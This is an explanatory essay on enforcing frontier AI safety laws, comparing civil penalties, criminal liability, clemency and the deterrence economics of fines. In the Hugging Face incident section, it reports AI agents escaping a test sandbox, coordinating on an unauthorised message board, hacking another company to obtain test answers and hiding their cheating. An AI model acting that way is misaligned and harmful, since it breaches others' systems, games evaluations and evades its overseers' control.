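# Civil and criminal enforcement of frontier AI safety duties: deterrence, enforcement capacity and clemency

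## Frontier AI safety duties and the difference between a civil penalty and a crime

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union (in its AI Act of 2024), California (in a 2025 statute known as SB 53) and New York (in the RAISE Act, also of 2025) legally require these companies to assess, limit, disclose or report the severe risks of their models. A government can punish a breach of these safety duties in two broad ways. It can seek a civil penalty, which is money the company pays to the government and which requires no criminal conviction. Or it can prosecute, which may leave the company or the people who run it with a criminal record. The three laws rely on money penalties, with maximums that range from $1 million in California to 3 per cent of a company's turnover in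 Europe. Whether serious breaches should also be crimes is an open question.

The choice between civil and criminal enforcement became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) proposed a new corporate offence to cover such cases. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the break-in, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation concerns the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" and may well end without charges, according to NDTV's *Arizona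 Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, President Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, Trump said a pardon was "always an option" for Nvidia's chief executive, against whom prosecutors had announced no charges, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Says Pardoning NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Is 'Always an Option'* (2026).

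### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. AI agents, programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet on 8 July, not for the first time, and on 11 July began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI never authorised and that about 700 had joined the attack, as Slabe reports. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on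 16 July and blamed an outside AI agent. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked it to the break-in the next day, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had opened five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Hugging Face's other models, applications and software packages were unaffected. OpenAI told law enforcement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. It also quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training runs and published a technical report on 26 August.

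### What the duties require

The duties that legislators have enacted or proposed come in five main kinds.

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. A framework is a document in which a company sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. A company breaches this duty if its framework promises certain tests before staff use a new model internally and the staff skip them.
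- Report serious incidents by a deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A company that learns of a reportable incident and tells the state two months later is in breach.
- Submit to an audit. Releasing a model without a required audit would be a breach. As passed in 2025, neither American statute demands an independent one, though the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would.
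- Make no false statements about safety. A company would breach this duty by assuring the public that it tests dangerous models in sealed environments when it knows that agents have been getting out of them.
- Do not release a model under prohibition. The breach here is going ahead after a court or regulator has forbidden it. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a still broader ban, on any further frontier work at OpenAI without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

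These five breaches differ in how wrongful they are. A late report may result from a poorly managed inbox, while a false safety claim may involve deliberate deceit, so there is unlikely to be a single answer to whether breaching an AI safety duty should be a crime.

According to Slabe, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena reviewed the new state statutes for the legal publication Lawfare and concluded that arguably none of them required anyone to report the July incident. The reporting duties in California and New York cover death, injury, damage on the order of a billion dollars, or a raised risk of such harm, so a break-in that exposes five datasets may not qualify. Bonta is therefore suing under older, more general law, alleging that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. He also alleges, in SGGP's account of the complaint, that OpenAI admitted to investigators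 more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and made only 27 of them public. No court has tested that claim. If it is true, it shows how many incidents a company can leave undisclosed when the duty to report is narrow.

### What separates a civil sanction from a criminal one

Only a public prosecutor can bring a criminal charge of this kind, whereas a regulator or an attorney general can pursue a civil penalty. In practice the offices overlap. An American state attorney general often has both civil and criminal powers, which is why Bonta and Mayes, who hold that office in different states, could take different approaches in the same week.

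The standard of proof is a more important difference. In a civil case, the government normally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not. In a criminal case, it has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a company's managers knew a safety claim was false, the government should win a civil case but lose a criminal one.

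Civil and criminal law also differ on fault, the state of mind or carelessness that a law requires, such as negligence, recklessness or knowledge. A legislature can impose a civil penalty for a missed deadline regardless of why the company missed it. Slabe would accept civil penalties without fault for late reports and unaudited releases. For crimes, he notes that the U.S. Supreme Court presumes a fault requirement where penalties and stigma are severe, and has largely confined crimes without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

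In the Hugging Face case, an argument about fault would depend on what OpenAI knew in the weeks before the break-in. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the board existed or grasp what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the company's technical report more harshly, concluding that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This looks like negligence at most if the warnings never reached anyone who understood them, but a prosecutor could argue recklessness if someone senior understood them and carried on. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents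 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, so the public has mostly the company's own account of who knew what in May and June.

A criminal defendant also has stronger procedural rights. The U.S. Supreme Court listed the main ones in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963): indictment, notice of the charge, a jury trial, a lawyer, and the power to confront hostile witnesses and compel favorable ones to appear. Civil defendants have some of these rights, but the government must provide all of them to punish someone for a crime. These rights make prosecutions slow and expensive, and they are also the main protection against punishing the wrong person.

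Only a criminal conviction can lead to prison as a punishment. A company cannot go to prison, so this difference concerns executives and employees. Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws as a policy adviser in Australia, says a negligent employer there risked a fine of tens of millions, while its officers risked prison sentences of as long as 25 years.

The last difference is public condemnation, on which Slabe rests much of his case. He argues that damages merely move money between two parties, while through a conviction the state declares the conduct wrong. He adds that a criminal court can order a company to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. This second point is weaker, because Bonta's suit is purely civil and also asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. If civil courts can restrain and reform a company, a conviction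 adds only stigma and, for individuals, the threat of prison. Slabe thinks the stigma of a corporate conviction affects real people, since shareholders could lose capital and officers could lose their careers. That is plausible, but it depends on how investors and employers behave, and it could be false for a company whose products everybody wants.

### When courts treat a civil penalty as a crime

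If the label settled everything, a legislature could avoid juries and the high standard of proof by calling every punishment "civil". American courts have a test to prevent this, and it comes from a case about citizenship. Federal law stripped Americans of their nationality if they left the country, or stayed away, to avoid military service. No conviction was necessary. In *Mendoza-Martinez* the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was punishment and that Congress could not impose it without a criminal trial. It listed seven questions that help to tell a punishment from a regulation:

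1. Does the sanction impose an affirmative disability or restraint?
2. Is it historically a form of punishment?
3. Does it apply only on a finding of *scienter*, that is, guilty knowledge?
4. Does it promote retribution and deterrence, the traditional aims of punishment?
5. Is the conduct already a crime?
6. Does the sanction have a rational connection to some purpose other than punishment?
7. Does it appear excessive in relation to that other purpose?

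The Court assigned no weights and warned that the answers may point in different directions. It did not work through them in that case because the history was clear enough. Members of Congress had described loss of citizenship as a penalty since Congress first imposed it on deserters and draft evaders in 1865.

The modern rule for money penalties comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997). A federal banking regulator concluded that John Hudson, the chairman of two small Oklahoma banks, and two colleagues had arranged loans in other people's names but for Hudson's benefit, and that the loans cost the banks almost $900,000. The three men settled in 1989, paying between $12,500 and $16,500 each and agreeing to stay out of banking unless regulators gave permission. Three years later a grand jury indicted them over the same loans. They objected that the Constitution forbids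 punishing a person twice for the same offence.

The bankers lost. A court first asks whether the legislature meant the sanction to be civil, which is usually clear from the statute. Here, Congress had called the banking penalties "civil" and had given an agency the power to bar people from the industry. The court then asks whether the sanction is nonetheless so punitive in form or effect that it is criminal. The seven questions guide this second step, but only the "clearest proof" will override the legislature's label, and the bankers had nothing close to it. The Court reasoned that money penalties and industry bans have not historically been punishments, and that a ban on banking is nothing like imprisonment. It agreed that the sanctions would deter others but did not think this made them criminal, because all civil penalties deter to some extent.

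With that, the Court in 1997 abandoned the test it had adopted in *United States v. Halper* (1989), which it now considered unworkable. Irwin Halper had overcharged Medicare, the public health insurer, by $9 on each of 65 claims. After his criminal conviction, he faced civil penalties of $130,000 for a fraud worth less than $600, and the Court treated a civil sanction so far out of proportion to the loss as a second punishment.

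Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but objected to the new wording. He said the "clearest proof" standard did not match the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier cases, in which it had simply applied the factors. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the whole exercise was unnecessary because the civil and criminal cases involved different offences. The civil violations concerned lending limits, while the criminal charges concerned conspiracy, misapplied funds and false bank entries.

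If a legislature calls a fine in a frontier AI statute a "civil penalty", it can generally expect the courts to accept that label, even if the sum is large enough to hurt. A ban on training frontier models would be harder to classify as civil or criminal. The Court accepted banking bans as civil partly because it saw them as withdrawing a privilege that the government had granted. American AI companies do not currently need a licence to train models, so the analogy is loose, though banning a company from training them would still be very different from imprisoning someone.

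*Hudson* also means that settling a civil case does not protect a developer from prosecution. The bankers' settlements expressly preserved the right of other federal authorities to act. If Stevens was right about separate offences, a civil penalty for filing an incident report late would not bar a prosecution for lying in it.

### Private damages and clemency

Private damages differ from both civil penalties and criminal punishment because the victim brings the case and the court awards a sum to make good the victim's loss. Hugging Face never sued OpenAI but went into partnership with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider AI industry, and he concedes that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. Some scholars want to strengthen private liability. Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for the harm their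 systems cause however careful they were, as the keepers of wild animals do. But even under Weil's rule, a victim would have to choose to sue, and the damages would reflect the actual loss. If the same agents had got into a hospital network without breaking anything, the hospital would have had little to claim. A government can seek a penalty without a willing victim, and it can punish a breach of duty that by luck hurt no one.

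Clemency is an act by an executive, such as a president or governor, that forgives an offence or reduces its punishment. It includes pardons, commutations and the remission of fines. The U.S. Justice Department lists the current president's grants in the Office of the Pardon Attorney's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025). Because a pardon forgives offences, the prospect of one might make the threat of prosecution a much weaker deterrent, while leaving the threat of a civil penalty or a victim's claim for damages largely intact.

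## The penalties in current AI laws and in proposed ones

Three American states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and none of these laws makes a breach a crime. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Act leaves most other penalties to the member states.

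| Law | Breaches that carry a penalty | Maximum | Who enforces | Fault | Individuals and private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Missing safety documents; false safety statements; unreported incidents; departing from the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | None, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | No penalty for executives; only whistleblowers can sue |
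| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus operating without a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for the daily penalty | As in California | No penalty for executives; no private suits |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, plus skipping the yearly audit | As in New York | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for the daily penalty | As in California | No penalty for executives; no private suits under the Act |
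| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models; misleading the Commission or refusing it access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, with court review | Intention or negligence | Fines on model providers only; no private claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Banned AI practices; other duties; misleading the authorities | 7% or €35 million; 3% or €15 million; 1% or €7.5 million | Member states | Largely left to national rules | Largely left to national rules |

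### What the state laws penalise

The three state laws share most of their wording and apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In each state, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required safety document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

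In this last kind of breach, a company breaks a rule that it wrote itself. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists the topics that these frameworks must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A company that promises to stop using a model internally after a failed test breaks the law if it carries on, whereas one that promises only to think about suitable measures has made a promise that it could hardly break. Companies may also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

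For most breaches, an attorney general need not show that anyone was careless, although carelessness might affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. For false statements, the standard is in effect negligence, because all three laws exempt a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. If a safety chief sincerely announced that the company's test environment was sealed but had never checked, the statement would be honest but probably unreasonable, so the company would be liable.

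The deadlines for reporting incidents also start at different points. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. The 72 hours in New York, and now in Illinois, run from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company there cannot gain time by failing to conclude that one has. All three states require companies to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

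Three of the laws' four definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, so the best argument that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable relies on the fourth. It covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Because they were being tested on hacking rather than deception, a state could argue that the fourth definition applied. It would still have to show a materially higher risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That would be hard,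 since the agents were looking for test answers.

The laws also have a gap for companies with little revenue. Every frontier developer has to report critical incidents and avoid false safety claims, but the main penalties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a frontier model, conceal an incident and owe no penalty under these clauses. An attorney general would have to use another law against it, as Bonta did against OpenAI. All three Acts allow this, because they preserve duties and remedies in other laws.

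The maximums apply per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. A company that failed to report ten incidents could owe up to $10 million in California. In New York or Illinois it could owe up to $28 million if every violation after the first carried the higher maximum. A defence lawyer would argue that a violation is only "subsequent" if it comes after a court has penalised an earlier one, and the wording allows that reading.

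New York and Illinois also require something close to registration. A large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. If it operates without a current statement, or files false information and fails to correct it, the state agency can, after a hearing, impose an administrative fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The larger penalties require a lawsuit. Neither law lets the agency refuse or cancel a filing, so registration is not the kind of licence that the bankers in *Hudson* needed.

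Illinois goes further than the other two states on audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is the same as for a false safety claim. Unfavourable findings carry no penalty in themselves, though they could give the attorney general evidence of other breaches. The duty to have a safety framework also starts only in 2028, so in the law's first year Illinois will mostly be able to penalise false statements, missing reports and unreported incidents.

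### How the American maximums fell

Legislators in California and New York originally wanted larger penalties. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also introduced the exemption for reasonable good-faith statements. The amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, which is partly why a company may not have to report a near miss.

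Negotiations over New York's RAISE Act also cut its proposed penalties by 90 per cent. The maximum for a first violation had been $10 million and became $1 million, while the maximum for later violations dropped from $30 million to $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The bill amending the act became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the bill also replaced New York's computing-power test for a large developer with California's revenue threshold.

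Illinois then adopted New York's reduced figures. The Daily Herald reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. They may have thought the audits worthwhile, or they may have wanted a third state law that closely resembled the first two, so we can infer little from their support about whether the penalties worry them. Whether penalties of this size can deter a frontier developer also depends on factors other than the maximum, such as the chance of getting caught.

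### Europe's larger fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

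However, the Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted "intentionally or negligently", whereas an American attorney general can seek a penalty for a late report without showing either. The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. When it sets the amount, it has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made under an official code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

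Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a company for supplying misleading information or for refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The American state laws have no equivalent penalty, because they give regulators no right to test a model.

Other breaches of the AI Act come under Article 99. The highest tier, 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, applies to banned uses of AI, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. That is more than twice the maximum percentage for a breach of the frontier-model rules. National authorities and the Commission divide enforcement of the Act between them, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model.

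*Article 99* of the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set penalties that "may also include administrative fines, warnings and non-monetary measures". This list is open-ended, so a member state could arguably add criminal penalties for the breaches that its own authorities police. It would have less room to do so for the duties on frontier models, because the Act provides a separate system of fines for these, imposed by the European Commission.

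### SB 1047 and the crime of perjury

California came closer to a criminal sanction in 2024 with SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut its model down fully and promptly before training began. The developer would also have had to give the attorney general access to the protocol.

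Early versions of SB 1047 required a senior officer to certify the company's compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division. The bill relied on an existing crime, "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury" in the words of the official digest that LegiPlex reproduces. In California, perjury means swearing to something important that one knows to be false, and it carries up to four years in prison. Other duties in the bill, such as those on operators of large computing clusters, carried only a civil penalty.

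Critics, including the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, misread the provision when they claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others might misuse their models. An honest mistake is not perjury, and neither is building a dangerous model and describing it truthfully. A better argument would have been that the provision required an officer to sign a sworn statement about safeguards for a technology that is hard to predict. Even an honest officer might have hesitated to sign, because a prosecutor might later read the statement with hindsight.

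In August 2024 the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury provision with civil penalties. He said that opponents had misrepresented the provision and that civil penalties were enough to deter lying to the government. This is plausible if the penalty is large and the lie is likely to be discovered. But SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, limits the penalty for a false safety statement to $1 million and includes no penalties for individuals. If an executive stands to gain far more than that from a successful launch, a penalty on the company may deter the executive much less than the risk of prison would.

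Newsom still vetoed SB 1047 the month after its criminal provision was dropped. Some of the bill's other ideas survived. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed third-party audits starting in 2028, and Illinois will begin requiring them that year.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher proposal on 3 September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established safety rules. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming", and Axios noted that day that its sponsors had not yet released the full text.

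A company that broke the proposed ban on AI superintelligence would be "subject to the corporate death penalty", meaning it would be forcibly shut down and legally dissolved, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence*. The people in charge could go to prison for up to 20 years. Gizmodo considers the bill very unlikely to pass under the current administration.

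SB 1047's perjury provision would have punished lies, and Slabe's proposed corporate offence would punish preventable harm. Sanders and Casar would punish the act of building the system, even if the builder was honest about it and nobody had yet been harmed. One argument for this is that if superintelligent AI could disempower humanity, as the sponsors fear, there might be nobody able to enforce a law that applied only after the harm. But who is punished would then depend heavily on how the law defines the banned system.

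*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government. The second covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is very loose for a law that could send people to prison for decades. It doesn't specify which humans the system is compared with or how many tasks count as a broad range, and some people would say that models already on sale meet it. A developer might also struggle to predict what an outsider could easily modify its model to do.

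The state laws avoid much of this problem by using computing power, which a developer can estimate before training starts. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends updates to the definitions, whether a company could tell in advance that they cover it. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. That may be acceptable when a definition just decides who has to publish a report. American courts can strike down a criminal law that gives people no fair warning of what it forbids, so a ban backed by prison would need a definition that is both relevant to the danger and clear beforehand, and nobody has an obviously good one.

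Dissolution also has practical problems. Most American companies are formed under state law, so a federal power to dissolve them would be unusual. Dissolving a company would not delete its models. Someone would have to take custody of them, and creditors might regard them as the company's most valuable remaining asset. A court order to secure or destroy the models would address the danger more directly.

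### What federal law would displace

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also preempt all state rules on a subject. SB 53 provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but this clause changes little, since the U.S. Constitution would have the same effect without it.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. This exception is less obvious but may matter more, because signing a contract is much easier than passing a statute. If a federal agency bought a model under a contract that barred the developer from disclosing incidents involving it, the developer could argue that California's reporting duty no longer applied to those incidents. New York and Illinois did not include this exception.

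All three states can also avoid duplicate reporting without federal preemption. Their agencies can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A company that opts in meets the state's requirements by complying with the federal standard. In California and New York, this covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. In Illinois, it can cover the whole Act, but only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would require audits, might qualify if its other terms were strict enough.

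A company that opts in and then breaks the federal standard also violates state law. The state attorney general could therefore seek the state penalty even if federal officials did nothing. Congress could end this arrangement by expressly displacing state rules for frontier developers. The Sanders–Casar ban would not obviously do so, because a company can refrain from building superintelligence and still report incidents to California.

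States have used the same power against their own cities. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state of Illinois. San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore could not make skipping a safety test a local offence.

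## How an expected penalty deters, and when it fails

The maximum penalty in a statute is a poor guide to whether companies will obey the statute, because violators often pay nothing. Economists therefore multiply the size of a sanction by the chance that the violator suffers it, and call the result the expected sanction. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. On his account, offenders want much the same things as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts by breaking the law.

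For a frontier AI safety duty, it helps to divide the chance of a sanction into three parts:

Expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of a case × chance of success × size of the sanction

- The chance of detection is the chance that someone with the power to act, such as an attorney general, learns of the violation. If only the company's own staff know about it, it remains undetected.
- The chance of a case is the chance that the authority then starts proceedings. It may not, for lack of staff, evidence or political will.
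- The chance of success is the chance that these proceedings end in a sanction, whether through a judgment or a settlement.
- The size of the sanction is what the violator ends up losing, which may be far less than the statutory maximum.

The threat of a sanction deters a violation if the expected sanction exceeds what the violator stands to gain.

### A $50 million shortcut

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion can save $50 million by skipping a safety step that the law requires. If the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, as in California, the company comes out $49 million ahead even if the state is certain to find out, sue and win. To make skipping the step unprofitable, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to count more than 50 separate violations.

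A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the European maximum for these duties, would be $1.2 billion. It would deter the company if the overall chance of a sanction exceeded about 4.2 per cent, which is $50 million divided by $1.2 billion. Suppose the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the chance of a case is 40 per cent and the chance of success is 50 per cent. The overall chance is the product of the three, 6 per cent, which makes the expected sanction $72 million, so the company should take the safety step. If it learns to hide violations better and the chance of detection drops to 20 per cent, the expected sanction falls to $48 million and skipping the step becomes profitable.

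If regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, the overall chance of a fine must be higher to deter a violation. If the European Commission typically imposed a third of the maximum, or $400 million, that chance would have to exceed 12.5 per cent.

A court could instead make the company hand over the $50 million it saved. Bonta has asked for something like this in his suit against OpenAI. But with an overall chance of 6 per cent that the company has to pay, its expected loss is only $3 million. Without an added penalty, taking back the gain can't deter a company that has any hope of getting away with the violation.

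Detection costs money, since someone has to pay for investigators and courts. It may therefore seem efficient to catch few violators and fine them enormously. If a government halves the chance of a sanction and doubles the fine, the expected sanction stays the same and the enforcement bill goes down. Becker showed that this reasoning is right if violators are indifferent to risk, but many people are not. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

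EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the chance of punishment, f is the punishment in money terms, Y is the income from the offence and U measures how much the offender values a given income. For people who dislike risk, a 6 per cent chance of losing $1.2 billion is worse than a certain loss of $72 million. For people who enjoy risk, it is better. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In his model, that is true only if offenders like risk. The founders of AI companies have often bet their careers on an unproven technology, so it would not be surprising if some of them did. Raising the chance of detection would then deter them more than raising the fine by the same percentage.

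Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, found that a government relying on fines alone should accept some under-deterrence, partly because preventing the last few violations can cost more than the harm it avoids. They also found that the best fine is higher for wealthier people. Their model concerned individuals, but it offers some support for Europe's practice of tying a company's maximum fine to its turnover.

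The law professor Gabriel Weil would rather tie penalties to risk. An early version of California's SB 1047 capped civil penalties at 10 per cent of the non-labour cost of training a model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that training costs may be only weakly correlated with danger. Turnover has the same problem, since a start-up with almost no sales would face a European maximum of €15 million however dangerous its model was. If the start-up could save $50 million by skipping a safety step, that fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be fined. Still, risk is much harder to measure than turnover, and companies would dispute any estimate of it.

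### Harm larger than the company

Suppose the developer in the example is worth $50 billion. It can pay a fine of $1.2 billion, which is 2.4 per cent of its value. But if its model caused $500 billion of harm, it could pay at most a tenth of that. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause. Threatening such a company with an even larger bill does not deter it further, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

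*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of losses, but the utility will treat it as a loss of $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

In Shavell's model, a company chooses a level of care that costs x and leaves a probability p(x) of an accident. If the accident would cause a loss of L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But if the company must pay for any accident and has assets of only y, it minimises x + p(x)y, and takes no care when y is small enough.

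Suppose the AI developer has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing the $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the risk entirely, although the benefit to everyone else would far exceed that cost. Its expected loss might be even lower, because a catastrophe could destroy much of the company's value before any court ruled, and the victims' claims might use up the rest. A civil penalty imposed afterwards would then add nothing to the company's loss.

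How badly this affects precautions depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a $400 million precaution would cut the risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company an expected $250 million, so the company won't take it. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the company's liability and saves an expected $500 million, so the company will take it.

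When a company can't pay for the worst outcome, negligence can give it a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. This is a problem for Weil, who favours strict liability for frontier AI. He argues that courts ask narrow questions about negligence, such as whether a driver was speeding, and rarely ask whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects them to check whether an AI company used standard safety techniques, which may not be good enough. Both arguments can be right, because negligence strengthens such a company's incentive to take precautions that courts already recognise but gives it little incentive to invent better ones.

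Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complain in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have confused injurers who cannot pay with injurers who escape detection. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection but not for a lack of assets. The two problems also make each other worse, and if detection is poor enough, even a very wealthy company is in effect judgment-proof. If the overall chance of a penalty is 6 per cent, the largest expected sanction a $50 billion company can face is $3 billion, so no fine will deter a violation worth more than that to the company. At 1 per cent, the limit is $500 million.

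### Penalising the breach instead of the harm

One argument for the Sanders–Casar ban was that some catastrophes would leave nobody to enforce the law. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that even a disaster well short of human extinction could prevent enforcement by leaving the legal system unable to function. The expected sanction would then be zero, whatever penalty the statute set, because no case could be brought.

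The main economic argument for penalising a breach of a safety duty before any harm occurs is that the fine can be small enough for the company to pay. Deterring a $50 billion company from skipping a $50 million safety step takes an expected sanction of just over $50 million. If the overall chance of being fined is 6 per cent, a fine of about $834 million is enough. The company can pay that while the courts are still open, and the government doesn't need to be able to collect $500 billion.

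Shavell sees two limits to this approach. First, it depends on the regulator's ability to choose the right precautions. California leaves the precautions to developers, and punishing a company for breaking a weak framework won't prevent much harm. Second, a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may build a dangerous model, with every required precaution, when it would be better not to build it.

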